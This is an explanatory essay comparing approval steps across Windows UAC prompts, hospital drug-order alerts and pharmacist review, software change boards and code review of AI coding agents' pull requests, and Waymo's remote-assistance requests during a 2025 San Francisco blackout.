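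Commenters on DeVaan's post were unconvinced. Many were happy with the default and wanted only one more prompt, for changes to the UAC level itself. Within days, Microsoft's *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* announced that changing the level would need approval, much as changing a password requires the old one. The settings page would also run with higher rights, so that ordinary programs could no longer send it false keystrokes.

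The commenters had the better argument. Most people change this setting once or never, so the prompt barely inconveniences them, while a silent change could disable all the other prompts. A prompt this rare about something this important was probably among the most useful Microsoft could show, but the company had been treating the number of prompts as the problem.

Zheng still objected to silent elevation, arguing in CRN's *Windows 7 UAC Still Contains Major Flaw* that the default let other programs run code with administrator rights without an alert. Russinovich describes one method, in which a program inserts its code into Explorer, the part of Windows that manages files, and uses Explorer's access to silent elevation. He also points out that malware can steal or delete a user's files with only standard rights, and that even Vista's prompts could not reliably keep it from gaining more rights.

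Silent elevation gave malware an easier route to administrator rights, but Vista's prompts had been a weaker defense than the dimmed screen made them seem. Microsoft accepted some extra risk in return for fewer prompts about its own programs.

### Administrator protection

Windows 11 now has an optional replacement for these prompts, called Administrator protection, that ends silent elevation. Users must approve every administrative task through Windows Hello, the sign-in system that accepts a face, fingerprint or PIN. According to Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026), Windows then creates an administrator token from a hidden, separate account, gives it to the approved program and destroys it when the program closes.

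The separate account matters more than the fingerprint. Under UAC, a program with administrator rights shares settings with the user's ordinary programs, and Russinovich had described how malware could change those settings to take control of the program. Separate accounts make this much harder, even if the user notices nothing. However, a user who approves a malicious program still gives it administrator rights.

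Ending silent elevation brings back some of Vista's interruptions. *Administrator Protection is Coming Soon to Windows 11* warns that users will see more prompts. People who tried the feature reported in replies to Brink's Windows forum guide, *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*, that AMD and Logitech software triggered approval prompts at sign-in, and one had the same trouble with an Intel graphics program. These are only a few anecdotes, but the problems closely resemble those with the webcam program and Messenger updater that Microsoft had to fix before Vista's release.

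Microsoft has introduced the feature slowly. It had published advice for developers by May 2025 and included the feature in the notes for an October 2025 update. *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7965* (2026) records that Microsoft re-enabled it for testers in March 2026. The general rollout began in August. Microsoft's release note *August 27, 2026—KB5120998* says that the feature is off by default and is "not classified as a formal security boundary", although Brink's guide also contains a description of it as a new security boundary. Some forum users said they had found the feature on without choosing it.

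In late September, Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026) still listed the feature as off by default. A month later, *I can finally say Windows Security looks like it belongs on Windows 11* (Huculak, 2026) reported that testers were getting a simpler way to manage it through the Windows Security app, with no date for everyone else. Leaving the feature off spares most people the extra prompts, but it also gives software makers less reason to stop their programs from triggering them.

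## Drug-order alerts in hospitals

Hospital prescribing software interrupts doctors much as Vista interrupted home users, by making them confirm something they have already decided to do. A doctor usually understands the decision better than a home user understood a software installer, but a wrong or late treatment can harm the patient.

When a doctor enters a drug order, the software compares it with the patient's record. It may check the dose against a normal range, or look for a conflict with a test result, an illness or another drug. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes the allergy check at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. An alert appears if the patient's record lists an allergy to the drug or a related one. For example, an order for codeine triggers an alert if the patient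 has a recorded allergy to morphine. The order then waits until the doctor accepts the warning or overrides it and picks a reason from a list.

Drug-order alerts are a form of synchronous confirmation. Overriding an alert amounts to approving the order a second time, so the override rate is a kind of approval rate.

### Notices, overridable alerts and hard stops

Hospitals can choose how hard a warning is to get past. A passive notice puts information on the screen without holding up the order. An overridable alert holds the order until the doctor responds, sometimes with one click and sometimes by giving a reason. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* calls this kind of alert a soft stop. The doctor cannot dismiss a hard stop, although some hospitals release the order once the doctor has consulted a pharmacist or specialist.

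Suppose a doctor orders an antibiotic for a patient on the blood thinner warfarin, and the combination makes bleeding more likely. A passive notice helps only if the doctor reads it. An overridable alert is harder to miss, but the doctor can still click through it without thinking. A hard stop blocks the order even if the doctor isn't paying attention, but if the patient needs both drugs, the doctor has to find another way to order them.

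### Why doctors override most alerts

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. In 2023, prescribers at the Birmingham hospital received 101,492 allergy alerts, about 278 a day, and overrode 98.9% of them.

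Most of the Birmingham alerts probably didn't point to real dangers, which makes these rates less alarming. In only 9.7% of the alerts, the doctor was ordering the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. In 70%, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, and in 52%, they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues presume that these patients had tolerated the drug. The records they analyzed don't show how patients reacted, but doctors seem unlikely to keep giving people drugs that made them seriously ill.

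Patients' records sometimes list side effects as allergies, such as the nausea that opioid painkillers often cause. *Allergy alerting and overrides for opioid analogues across two health systems* (Bates, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined 700,493 alerts about opioids. Clinicians overrode 71.8% of them, and only 29.3% of the overridden alerts concerned a true immune reaction.

Pharmacists' reviews of overridden alerts are better evidence of whether the overrides were justified than the reasons doctors select. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that software at a Belgian teaching hospital produced 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions between 2019 and 2021, and prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. The hospital's pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations.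 So about one reviewed override in 40 led to an accepted change, even though these alerts were supposed to be the most serious. Almost half of all the alerts concerned one combination of two types of blood thinner. The software also compared orders that were too far apart in time and did not use some relevant test results.

Doctors are not always right to override alerts, however. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review of 23 studies, found that the share of overrides that expert reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For allergy alerts, it was at least 63.4% in every study, but for drug-interaction alerts it ranged from zero to 95%. An override rate of 90% could therefore reflect good judgment in one hospital and dangerous prescribing in another.

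Doctors in Birmingham also showed signs of carelessness. They overrode 98.5% of alerts that listed a potentially life-threatening reaction, barely less than the 98.9% for milder ones. In informal conversations, they told Masud and colleagues that clinicians often anticipated false alarms and selected a meaningless reason for the override, such as the default. Such an override can be correct even if the doctor gave it no thought, but a doctor with that habit may also override the rare alert that matters. This looks like the habituation that Vista's prompts encouraged.

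A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, describes similar findings from British hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts in a shift reported greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than 10. The nurses with more alerts may also have had busier shifts, which could explain part of the difference.

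Some alerts do improve prescribing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported a benefit to prescribing, and most of those that reported on patients' health found a benefit there too. But researchers probably tend to study carefully designed alerts, so these results may be weak evidence about the thousands of routine warnings that doctors dismiss.

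### The warfarin trial

In August 2006, Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues began a randomized trial of a warning that doctors could hardly avoid. It appeared when someone ordered warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic sold as Bactrim and Septra. The combination makes bleeding complications much more likely. Strom told Penn Medicine that this was one of the "very, very few drug interactions" known to matter. False alarms should therefore have been less of a problem than with most alerts.

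According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the researchers randomly divided 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals into two groups and analyzed results for 1,971 of them (1,872 resident physicians and 99 nurse practitioners). In one group, the warning appeared whenever a clinician ordered either drug for a patient already on the other, or ordered both at once. It stated that the system could not process the order.

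Clinicians could get past the warning by stating in the order that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, or they could bypass the software by telephoning the pharmacist. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could still get the order through, but only by a deliberately inconvenient method. In the comparison group, a pharmacist telephoned the prescriber about the combination, which was the hospitals' usual practice.

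The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug that had triggered the alert within ten minutes.

| Group | Alerts analyzed | Not reordered within ten minutes | Reordered within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly hard stop | 194 | 111 (57.2%) | 83 (42.8%) |
| Usual pharmacist call | 148 | 20 (13.5%) | 128 (86.5%) |

The stop produced the desired response more than four times as often as the usual arrangement. At the comparison group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have had that result, so the stop accounts for roughly 85 more. The ten-minute limit may exaggerate the difference, because an order that a pharmacist called and persuaded a doctor to cancel after 15 minutes would not have counted as a success.

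The hospitals' ethics board first rejected the trial because it thought the stop would obviously work, so withholding it from the comparison group would be unethical. It later approved the trial on the condition that the researchers monitor patients and end it early if anyone was being hurt. The researchers found four patients in the stop group who had needed a drug immediately and received it late. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, for up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The trial ended in February 2007, about a month early. None of the four was harmed, according to Penn Medicine, but the researchers considered the delays clinically important.

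The stop kept clinicians from prescribing the two drugs together, as its designers intended. The delays happened because these four patients' clinicians had been right to order the drug. An ordinary alert would have delayed a clinician who was right by a few seconds, but this one required a telephone call to the pharmacy unless the exception for pneumonia applied. Under the rule for approval steps, the stop raised the catch rate but also refused more good actions.

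The trial counted a response as desired if the doctor didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes, even if the patient needed it. The 111 desired responses therefore probably include the four delays. Someone who looked only at the 57.2% would miss those delays and consider the trial a clear success.

The four delays do not prove that the stop did more harm than good. They amount to about one for every 50 alerts, and the roughly 85 extra changed orders may have prevented some bleeding. If one in 20 of those changes had prevented a serious bleed, for example, the stop would have prevented about four bleeds and caused four delays. The main result measured changes in orders, not bleeds, so it can't show whether the benefit outweighed the harm. But the ethics board had good reason to end the study, because it had found definite delays and could only guess at the benefit.

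The hospitals kept their system of calls from pharmacists. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. The 2025 review of 69 studies mentions another alert with an unwanted effect. It was meant to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment for heart surgery patients, but surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced it.

### The pharmacist's queue

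Hospitals also use asynchronous approval, in which an order waits while the doctor sees other patients. After the doctor signs the order, it joins an electronic queue, and a pharmacist reviews it before the patient receives the drug. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* explains that the pharmacist considers the patient's age, weight, kidney function, allergies and other drugs, along with the dose and how often the patient will take it.

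American hospital inspectors expect pharmacists to review nearly all drug orders in advance, but staff can skip the review if a patient is critically ill and waiting could cause harm. Strom's trial had no general exception for urgent cases. Its software recognized one medical reason for the drug combination, and a clinician with any other reason had to call the pharmacist.

A pharmacist is also more likely to notice a problem than a doctor confirming their own order, because the pharmacist has different training and did not choose the drug.

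*Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*, by Ojha, Anderson and colleagues, examines pharmacists' reviews of 13,404 orders for ten common drugs at Mayo Clinic hospitals over a few days in April 2022. The pharmacists approved 98% of the orders as written. The other 271 were rejected, changed or withdrawn before approval.

The 271 included duplicates and orders that doctors withdrew before a pharmacist had approved them, so not all were doctors' mistakes that pharmacists caught. On the other hand, pharmacists may find more errors in complicated orders. The researchers chose the ten drugs, which included common painkillers and laxatives, partly because they were simple to check. The study also treated the pharmacist's decision as correct, so it could not count the errors pharmacists missed or calculate their catch rate.

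The median review took ten seconds. Some took much longer, so pharmacists probably spent more than eight minutes of total review time for each of the 271 orders that did not go through unchanged. That is worthwhile if the change prevents an injury but excessive if it moves a laxative from morning to evening. The ten seconds don't include the time an order waits in the queue, which matters more to the patient.

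Ojha and colleagues also tested whether software could approve routine orders. Pharmacists wrote rules for each drug that covered factors such as dose, allergies, test results and duplicate orders. The software applied the rules in the background, and the reviewing pharmacists couldn't see the results. It did not approve any real orders, which kept the study within pharmacy regulations.

The rules would have let 7,493 orders, or 56%, skip the pharmacist. These included 105 of the 271 orders that had been changed or had not gone through. The researchers examined the patients' charts and found that many of the 105 involved only schedule changes or duplicate orders, and that none suggested a significant safety problem. Pharmacists would still have had to review the other 5,911 orders, of which 2.8% were changed or did not go through, compared with 2.0% of all orders. The rules would have saved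 a lot of work, but they were not very good at picking out the orders that needed a pharmacist.

### Showing doctors fewer alerts

The best evidence that removing alerts can help comes from intensive care. General prescribing software isn't designed for critically ill patients. The review *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* estimates that intensive care clinicians override about 90% of interaction alerts. About 84% of these overrides appear appropriate.

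*The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) sets out the plan for a trial of alerts chosen for intensive care. Nine Dutch units each switched to the new alerts at a different time, in random order. After the switch, doctors saw only warnings about drug combinations considered high-risk. The trial included 9,887 patients.

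Patients received an average of 35.6 high-risk drug combinations per 1,000 doses before the switch and 26.2 afterward. After adjusting for differences between units and other factors, the researchers estimated a 12% reduction. Patients also had shorter stays in intensive care, and staff properly monitored more of the remaining high-risk combinations.

This is more persuasive than a fall in the number of alerts, because it shows that patients received fewer dangerous combinations. But removing irrelevant alerts may not explain the whole improvement. Only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial, so only those five tested the effect of showing doctors less. The other four went from no alerts to a few good ones, which could also have helped.

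Most other proposals have weaker evidence. Bates and colleagues recommend turning 46.4% of interruptive opioid alerts into passive notices, based on how severe the recorded reaction was and whether it was a true allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that hospitals could safely suppress 52% to 70% of allergy alerts because the patient has had the drug before. At Birmingham, that would remove about 53,000 to 71,000 alerts a year.

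The lower figure is safer because it covers only patients who received the drug after the allergy was recorded. The higher one adds patients who received it only before then, and in some of those cases the earlier dose may have caused the recorded reaction. Suppressing all 71,357 alerts would also remove 718 of the 1,074 that doctors accepted. Nobody knows whether accepting those alerts prevented any harm, but a hospital should find out before it switches them off.

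Fewer alerts might not change doctors' behavior right away, either. Doctors still overrode 98.8% of the 30,135 Birmingham alerts for drugs that the patient had no record of receiving. Many of these alerts may have been irrelevant for other reasons, such as a very loose connection between the two drugs. Doctors may also have stopped distinguishing between alerts, in which case they would need time with a more reliable system before they started reading them again.

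Some alerts malfunction and need repair, because doctors can't make them useful by being more careful. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, from the Mayo Clinic, gives the example of a warning that a new patient's list of home medicines needs checking. Pharmacists and doctors share that task, and the alert appeared if a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished.

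Machine learning could use more details than fixed rules do, such as how severe a past reaction was. One approach is to learn from each doctor's past responses and hide the alerts they would probably override. The 2026 review of prescribing and nursing reports that this has worked only in studies at single sites. A model trained on the Birmingham overrides could also learn to hide alerts about life-threatening reactions, since doctors overrode nearly all of those too. Patient outcomes would be a better guide than doctors' habits.

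*Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, another 2026 review, describes HELIOT, a prototype that reads written descriptions of past reactions and checks whether the patient has since tolerated the drug. In its developers' tests on synthetic patients, it was more accurate than conventional alerts, but there is no evidence yet of any effect on real patients.

The review also discusses letting software suggest corrections to the allergy list. If a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy has taken the related drug amoxicillin without trouble, the software could propose downgrading the allergy. Hospitals would have to decide who may approve such a change, because a mistaken one could remove a warning the patient needs. But a clinician would have to consider the question properly only once, whereas the Birmingham patients whose orders triggered allergy alerts had an average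 of 11 alerts each in one year.

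## Change approval and code review in software teams

Software teams usually approve changes through a queue, as hospital pharmacists do with drug orders. A developer finishes a change, asks for approval and starts on something else. The wait doesn't interrupt anyone's work, but it can make the change riskier to release.

### From a developer's computer to the live service

Suppose a developer at a bank wants to correct how its app rounds interest. She edits a separate copy of the program's code, called a branch, and automated tests check that the program still works. She opens a pull request, a page that shows colleagues which lines she wants to change in the team's main copy. A colleague reads the change, perhaps asks for corrections, and approves it. The team can then merge it into the main copy and later release it to customers.

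Some companies also require approval from a change advisory board before the release. The board consists mostly of managers and specialists from outside the team and meets every week or so. The developer describes the change, its risks and how to undo it, and the board approves, refuses or postpones the change.

Code review by a colleague and approval by a change board are both asynchronous, but the colleague reads the code itself and may answer within hours. The board usually works from a description and answers at its next meeting. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, a guide from a Google research program on how teams deliver software, warns that people this far removed from a change may not understand its implications.

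### Surveys of outside approval

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) surveys people who build and run software. It measures a team's speed by how often the team releases changes and how long a finished change takes to go live. It measures stability by how quickly the team restores service after a failure and by the change fail rate, the share of changes that damage the service and need repair.

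In their 2018 book *Accelerate*, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analyzed surveys from 2014 to 2017. Teams that needed approval from a manager or board outside the team released less often, took longer over each release and recovered more slowly from failures. The researchers found no correlation between outside approval and the rate at which changes failed. They concluded that outside approval "simply doesn't work to increase the stability of production systems", a passage quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*.

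DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 new respondents and sorted them into four groups, from elite to low performers. Respondents whose organizations required outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. The researchers again found no evidence that outside approval was associated with fewer failures. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be elite performers, so some of the poor performance may come from confusing procedures rather than approval itself.

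These are correlations between survey answers and can't show that boards make teams perform badly. Large organizations with old, tangled systems tend to have both boards and slow releases. DORA points out that organizations often add approvals after failures, so poor performance may lead to boards as well as result from them. The performance groups are also defined partly by speed, and waiting for a board takes time almost by definition. Only 12% of the respondents were low performers, so the figure of 2.6 rests on about 120 people.

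The lack of correlation between boards and failures matters more, because boards exist mainly to prevent failures. But boards could still have a real benefit that the survey doesn't show. If the firms with the most fragile systems set up boards, and the boards brought their failures down to the average, the survey would find no correlation.

### Boards in banks and insurers

*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a report by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, used data from 23 financial firms that together made over a million changes to live systems in 2019. Overall, 1.6% of changes caused an incident, meaning an interruption to a service or a drop in its quality. The rate was 3.8% for major changes, which usually go to a board. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year.

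The regulator questioned the boards' effectiveness because of this, but an approval rate is weak evidence of what share of harmful changes the boards stopped. The firms released nearly 68,000 major changes, which led to about 2,600 incidents. If boards had reviewed all of these and approved exactly 90% of what they saw, they would have refused about 7,600 others. They would have stopped about three-quarters of the harmful changes if every refused change was harmful, but only a tenth if they refused changes at random. Developers may also prepare a change more carefully when they know a board will question them about it.

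Emergency changes offer a rough comparison, because firms hurry them through some of the usual checks. About 1.5% of them caused a new incident, a slightly lower share than for other changes. The FCA suggests that staff may take more care in an emergency, but also that an incident may already be open for the problem they are fixing. If staff recorded new faults under that incident, the 1.5% figure understates how often emergency changes caused problems.

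Regulated firms have reasons besides catching bugs to use approval boards. Rules often require someone other than the author to approve a change, so that a dishonest developer cannot secretly alter a payment system. According to Octopus Deploy, some companies set up boards to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law on company accounts. DORA argues that a colleague's recorded approval of a pull request can meet the same requirement without a meeting.

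However, a colleague's approval does less than a board's to coordinate teams. Firms in the British review agreed that the most consistent risk factor was a project's dependence on other projects. A board that sees every planned change might notice that two teams intend to alter the same database on the same night.

The FCA also found fewer incidents at firms that had governed changes the same way for more than a year. Firms that did more of their work the way DORA favors, with developers and operations staff working closely together, had a slightly higher failure rate, though the sample was too small to be conclusive. DORA would keep boards for coordination and for decisions such as whether to accept more risk to meet a deadline. That seems sensible, since a board can judge timing from a description of the change but would have to read the code to find a bug.

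### Why waiting can add risk

A slow approval process also changes what people submit. If every release needs the same form and meeting, a team can save effort by combining several changes into one release. DORA's *Working in small batches* identifies this kind of fixed overhead per release as one reason for large batches.

Suppose a team finishes one small change each day from Monday to Friday. Even after a colleague's review, each change has a 5% chance of containing a fault that breaks the service. The team can release each change on the day it is ready, or release all five on Friday after a board meeting. If a release fails, the team undoes all of it.

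| | Five separate releases | One weekly batch |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait before release | None | 2 days |
| Expected faulty changes per week | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance that a given release fails | 5% | 23% |
| Changes to search when a release fails | 1 | 5 |
| Good changes undone per week, on average | 0 | 0.88 |

The expected number of faults is the same, because waiting does not alter the code, but batching makes each fault harder to trace and more disruptive. When a separate release fails, the team knows which change to suspect, undoes it and leaves the others live. When a batch fails, the team has to search through five changes, including one that its author last thought about on Monday, and customers lose the good changes in the meantime.

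Some faults appear only when two changes interact, and five changes form ten pairs. Releasing all five together introduces all ten pairs at once. If the team instead releases one change a day from Monday to Friday, the same ten pairs build up gradually, with one added on Tuesday and four on Friday.

A board could still be worthwhile, even though each week's five changes would wait a total of ten days. If it stopped half the faulty changes, it would prevent one fault every eight weeks, which might well justify the delay at a bank. If it stopped 5% of them, it would prevent one fault every 80 weeks, with the same delay.

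The 2019 survey supported the DORA researchers' hypothesis that more approvals are associated with slower and larger releases, which in turn are associated with more failures. Part of the link with failures may come from how failures are counted. In the example, 23% of the weekly batches fail, compared with 5% of the small releases, although both methods let through the same number of faults. If respondents estimate their failure rate as the share of releases that fail, large batches will look more error-prone than they are. The British firms with smaller, more frequent releases also had fewer incidents, but simple changes are easier to split, so the simplicity of these firms' changes may explain some of the difference.

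DORA warns of a vicious cycle in which an organization responds to failures with more approvals, which lead to larger batches of changes and then to more failures. Even if the effect on the number of faults is small, each failure would probably take longer to sort out in a larger batch.

### When an AI agent writes the change

A coding agent can open a pull request much as a developer does. Someone describes a task, the agent works on its own branch, and a person reviews the finished change. Many agents also ask permission to run particular commands while they work, but the pull request review happens after the agent has finished, so the system doesn't have to save a half-done task while it waits for the reviewer.

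This design has two advantages over asking during the work. The pull request can wait until the reviewer is free, so nobody has to interrupt another task. The reviewer can also reject all of the work. The main copy of the code has not changed, so a rejection wastes only some computing and the reviewer's time. Rejecting a week of a colleague's work would waste more and be more awkward.

Developers have adopted the design quickly. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes AIDev, a dataset of over 456,000 pull requests that five coding agents opened on the code-sharing site GitHub. *AIDev* (2026) describes a later version, which runs to 1 August 2025 and contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories (stores of a project's code).

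Studies agree less about how often people accept the agents' work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that some studies find lower acceptance rates than for human pull requests, while another finds higher rates for the agents Claude and Codex. Agents have improved since researchers collected most of these data, so the older rates may be out of date.

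Agarwal and colleagues also followed 2,860 GitHub repositories up to February 2026. The median time from opening to merging an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026. For human pull requests, it rose from about five hours to eight. These times combine the wait for a reviewer with the review itself, so they don't show how long the wait was.

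They also combine two very different groups. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, examined the more popular repositories in *AIDev* and found that, of the agents' pull requests that were merged, 57.7% were merged within six minutes. Those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stayed open, even after Russo allowed for the agent and the size of the change. A fast average may therefore mean that some projects hardly check the agents' work.

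Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate of about 14% for humans' pull requests. But the reviews were less independent. The table shows who took part. Its shares without review are higher than those for 2026 because they are averaged across projects over the whole period.

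| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who launched the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The 40.1% is more worrying if the agent counts as a tool rather than an author, because the person who launched it is then approving their own work. In that case, a bank that requires approval from someone other than the author would have to find another reviewer. If the agent counts as the author, the person who launched it is a second reviewer. That person knows what they wanted, but if they described the task badly, they may not notice the same mistake in the result.

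AI agents do much of the reviewing of other agents' pull requests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared human and agent pull requests from the same repositories. Among agents' pull requests with a recorded review, AI reviewers alone had commented on 57.6%, people alone on 8.1%, and both on the rest. For human pull requests, the figure for people alone was 25.2%. Some maintainers read a change without leaving a comment, so these figures probably understate how much people check.

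### Where the cost goes

Agents can produce pull requests faster than people can read them. Suppose a team's reviewers can properly read ten a day, and its agents open twelve. After 20 working days, 40 are waiting, and a new one will wait four days. The team can find more time for reviewing or give the agents less to do. It can also spend a sixth less time on each pull request, which stops the queue from growing, but reviewers may then miss more defects without anyone noticing.

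Changes also go stale while they wait for review. Colleagues keep merging other work, so a pull request that fitted the main branch on Monday may conflict with it by Friday. A person or the agent then has to revise it, and the reviewer has to read it again, even though nothing was wrong with the original work.

Much of the evidence for a growing backlog comes from companies that sell tools to software teams. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) presents data from the testing company CircleCI showing 40% more automated test runs on unfinished branches on a typical day in August 2026 than in the first quarter, yet most teams were not delivering software correspondingly faster. According to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, the median pull request grew 64% between July 2025 and June 2026, from 44 to 72 lines. Agents' own pull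 requests may not be the cause, because *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that they changed fewer lines on average than human ones.

DORA's surveys also suggest that checking has not kept up. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*. Harvey (2025) summarizes the results in *DORA 2025*: AI improved the flow of changes but often reduced stability. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a "verification tax", the time developers spend checking generated code, and gives the example of code piling up while it waits for manual security review. A backlog in checking would explain the survey results, but so would reviewers promptly approving faulty code.

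Reviewers under pressure may also read less carefully. Agarwal and colleagues analyzed a sample of 3,100 online articles and Reddit threads, in which developers described skimming and rubber-stamping as they had more to review. Some said that polished code made them less vigilant. These are opinions, some of them from vendors, but the researchers also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which the same reviewers approved more and commented less over time. That looks like approval fatigue, although reviewers may also have learned which agents to trust. Less careful reading is compatible with the fall in unreviewed pull requests, since reviewers can cover more pull requests while giving each one less attention.

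Comment counts do not clearly show how carefully people review agents' pull requests. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that agents' pull requests drew more comments on average, but the overall difference was negligible. A comment may also be an instruction to the agent rather than a sign of careful reading. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were such instructions.

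In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 239 people with experience of code review described how they decide what deserves their time. They wanted a limited change, a reason for it that fitted the project, evidence of testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. Without these, the reviewer has to work out what the change is for and whether anyone has tried it. The respondents did not reject changes simply because an AI had written them.

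Many projects now ask for something similar. Rahman and colleagues cite Hora and Robbes, who found rules about AI in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most popular repositories. Of those rules, 78% allowed AI assistance and 74% required human involvement. Such rules return some of the checking to the person who launched the agent, which seems fair because that person chose the task and benefits from the result. But measures to protect reviewers' time may also keep out newcomers. Rahman and colleagues also cite Afroz and colleagues, who estimated that projects merged 18% fewer of the pull requests from one-time contributors than they otherwise would have.

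Teams can also review according to risk. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Tests do not run in the live service, so a mistake in one does no immediate harm. But a test that checks the wrong thing can let later faults through, and reviewers who are short of time are likely to rely on tests more.

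## Waymo's confirmation requests during the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out many of the city's traffic lights. Robotaxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, then sent confirmation requests faster than its staff could answer them. Unlike a pull request, which can wait in a queue for days while people do other work, a driverless car waiting for an answer may be stopped in the middle of a street.

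### How remote assistance works

When a Waymo robotaxi's software classifies a situation as ambiguous, it can send a question to a remote assistance agent, a person in an operations center who reviews the situation and replies but does not steer the car. The agent then returns to a shared pool and takes the next request from another car. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), agents do not watch the cars continuously, and the software can use or reject their advice.

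Other companies have similar arrangements. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how their remote staff worked. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. In its reply to Markey, Waymo mentioned a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path.

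Most of Waymo's requests don't work as approval steps. A car may send a request even when it could confidently go on, and Waymo told Markey that the cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. These requests resemble asynchronous approval, since the car keeps working on the problem while it waits. At some dark traffic lights, however, the cars used synchronous confirmation, stopping until a person confirmed that they could cross.

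In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. They worked in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. A message typically took 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American center, and 250 milliseconds if the center was abroad. The average time from a car's question to the agent's answer, including the agent's thinking time, was "a matter of seconds".

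The fleet has grown since. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) put it at 4,000 cars in October, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027. Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*, reported more than half a million rides a week in November, up from 400,000 in February. Waymo expects its cars to send fewer requests per mile as the software improves, so the staff won't need to grow as fast as the fleet. That makes sense for ordinary days, but the average is a poor guide to how many cars may need help at once.

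### The evening of 20 December

The outage began with a fire at an electrical substation and affected nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing about the outage to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also asks a human agent to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to go, and waits for the answer.

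Lights began to fail around noon, but Waymo reported no notable problems in the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. it started bringing some cars back because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal, agents took longer to reply, and some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or return them to the depot. It resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

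Fortune describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. One resident counted five Waymos crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

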